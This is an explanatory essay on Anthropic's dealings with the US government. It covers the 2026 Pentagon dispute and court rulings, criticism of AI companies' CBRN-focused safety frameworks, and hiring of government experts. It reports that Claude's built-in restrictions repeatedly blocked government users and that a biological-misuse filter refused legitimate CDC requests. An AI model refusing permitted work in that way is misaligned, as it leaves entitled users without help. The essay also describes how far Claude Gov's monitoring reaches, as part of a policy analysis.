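In August, Anthropic advertised for someone to run its policy on conventional weapons. The listing, *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), covers threat models, evaluations and difficult cases that other staff pass on. Almost nobody may lawfully make a chemical weapon, but armies buy missiles and drones every day, and some of those armies are Anthropic's customers. The new manager therefore has a problem that mostly doesn't arise in the chemical job, which is how to write rules that would stop the Yemeni group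 in Anthropic's threat report without stopping every American defence contractor.

### One government, three roles

Anthropic's testing and selling overlap closely, as its announcement of the advisory council shows. The company listed a $200 million partnership with the Pentagon, access to Claude for 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a $1 offer to all three branches of government. It also listed its nuclear safeguards and its testing with government institutes. NNSA provides expertise and tests Claude, and it also oversees thousands of Claude's users because Livermore is a weapons laboratory that works for NNSA.

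The overlap dates back to at least 2024, when Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported the first nuclear tests. AI companies were already competing for government contracts, and the week before the report, Anthropic had announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services and the defence contractor Palantir.

Some overlap between customers and testers is unavoidable because only governments employ people with recent experience of designing nuclear weapons. A customer that depends on a model also has a good reason to test it properly. But a company might hesitate to tell a large customer that the model is unfit for a task, and an agency that wants the model might not look very hard for faults. If the two fall out, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in 2026, the company could lose its tester and source of expertise along with the contract.

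### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The military had seemed satisfied with Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence work and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

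In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for permission to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The first argument is the sort of judgement a risk team makes, because it depends on how a model behaves and fails. The second is mainly political, and an AI company has less special expertise in that area.

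A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that, in a tense exchange, the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence. The official's version may be wrong, but it explains the military's fear of having to negotiate an exception while a missile is in the air.

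On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. Otherwise, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Shortly afterward, Altman announced that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required "human responsibility for the use of force". These terms sound much like Anthropic's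 position, though a commander can be responsible for a strike without having chosen the target.

The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons soon threatened a partnership both sides supported, which aimed to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists. NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders, and the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. By April, however, the NSA was starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports that the court cites.

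### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. One law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The other is easier to satisfy because it refers to "any person" and includes manipulating the system.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on the first law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum suggesting that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also tested each new version before using it. Lin permanently blocked the government's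 measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic built into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A disagreement over a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Katsas rejected the free-speech claim because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

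Anyone who works on safeguards has reason to worry about this ruling. The restrictions Katsas describes include Claude's refusal to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The majority treated built-in restrictions as evidence against a supplier, though it did not object to those refusals in themselves. Other frontier companies build in similar restrictions.

The majority was probably referring in part to a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Filters against biological misuse are a likely cause, since a public-health agency has to ask about dangerous germs. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. A filter that blocks disease experts needs fixing, but giving trusted users different access does that without treating the company as a saboteur.

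Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is true of every company's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer based the case mainly on trust, warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

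Thayer (2026) makes a better argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeal, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but a weaker reason to use a power that Congress designed mainly to stop sabotage.

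On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to base a forecast on. As of November the appeals ruling stood, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department, even though Lin had struck down the other designation.

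The dispute is evidence against the simplest conflict-of-interest worry, that a company will do whatever a big customer wants. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its council of well-connected former officials evidently could not prevent the breakdown.

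But other companies have now seen that a refusal can hurt the company that makes it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) also concludes that most commercial AI firms seem willing to work with the military. The next risk team that finds a model unreliable for a military task will have to persuade executives who remember what happened to Anthropic.

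### Does the focus on CBRN weapons hide military uses?

Heidy Khlaaf, who called Anthropic's nuclear classifier security theatre, has also criticised the companies' priorities more broadly. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that years of debate about hypothetical CBRN weapons have drawn attention away from armies' existing use of AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. Their main examples are the systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which they say facilitated many civilian deaths in Gaza.

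Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that none of those is a general-purpose model like Claude or ChatGPT, but they expect the same kinds of error to recur as defence contractors adapt commercial models. These models have learned from huge amounts of personal information, which could help an army or its enemies find and track people. The researchers therefore want developers to remove personal data from training, and think military AI may need to be separate from commercial models altogether.

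A focus on CBRN weapons can also shape the rules. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³, a thousandth as many, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model at the time reached the general threshold, and a model that chose targets for an air force could have stayed well below it.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) extend the criticism to the companies' capability thresholds. In older safety-critical industries, society decides how much risk it will tolerate, and the builder has to show that a system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have replaced this process with vague standards of their own, which make it easier for armies to adopt unsafe systems. For example, the thresholds that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety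 Frameworks* quotes from one developer cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but set no limit on how often a model may mistake a civilian for a soldier.

The companies have good reasons to address the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons first. A pandemic could kill far more people than any targeting error, and a virus can't be recalled once it is released. Terrorists don't have the lawyers, commanders and elected leaders who usually oversee an army and can stop it. A company can also refuse a military customer during contract negotiations, but it needs tests and filters to stop a stranger from misusing its models.

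The critics can reply that deaths that are certain should count for more than speculative ones. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, so a targeting system that wrongly kills 200 people a year does twice as much harm on average. Defenders of the focus on catastrophic risk would answer that averages are a poor guide to disasters from which a society might never recover. Both arguments depend on probabilities that nobody knows well, so neither justifies ignoring the other danger.

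The argument about contracts is weaker than it looks because, by Lin's account, Anthropic has no technical way to enforce its terms on the Pentagon and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security customers, records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and its monitoring cannot block anything. Most of the safeguards described in companies' risk reports would therefore do little about misuse by a military customer.

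Events since 2024 have strengthened both sides' arguments. Khlaaf and colleagues' description of biological risk as "hypothetical" is less convincing now that Anthropic acts as if its models have crossed the threshold. Their claim that neural networks cannot solve problems outside their training data is hard to believe after OpenAI's Astra found previously unknown software flaws. Removing personal data from training would achieve less today, because an AI agent can search for a person online. But the Pentagon dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are very close to the subjects they had said deserved more attention.

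Anthropic has moved somewhat toward the critics' position by testing for the ability to locate people and design weapons, but these tests came from its investigations of misuse, so they are more relevant to its adversaries than to its military customers. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) suggests measuring military abilities such as automatic target recognition alongside CBRN and cyber abilities, which is a sensible compromise. A benchmark could not settle whether an army should use such a system, but it would at least give the company's directors a number to ask about.

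### Does government lose its experts?

Some people worry about the opposite, that companies will take experts the government needs. The board and council appointments probably deprived the government of little expertise, since these people had already left their posts. Mid-career specialists are harder to replace. Anthropic's chemical-weapons job requires years of experience that people mostly gain in government, the armed forces or their contractors, and its lowest salary is well above the top of the ordinary US civil-service scale.

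Few specialists move from government to AI companies, but the field is so small that even a few departures can matter. Suppose a government has 20 chemists who can judge a model's answers about nerve agents, and AI companies hire five of them. The remaining 15 have to test more models from more developers. Each of the five now sees only one company's models and will gradually lose touch with secret work. But they can examine a model months before a government tester gets access, and can have a safeguard changed the same week. Whether the public gains depends on how many specialists leave and whether the government can replace them, and there seems to be no public count of those who have left.

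Higher government salaries would help, but money is not the only reason to leave. CAISSI's lack of a permanent leader may be another.
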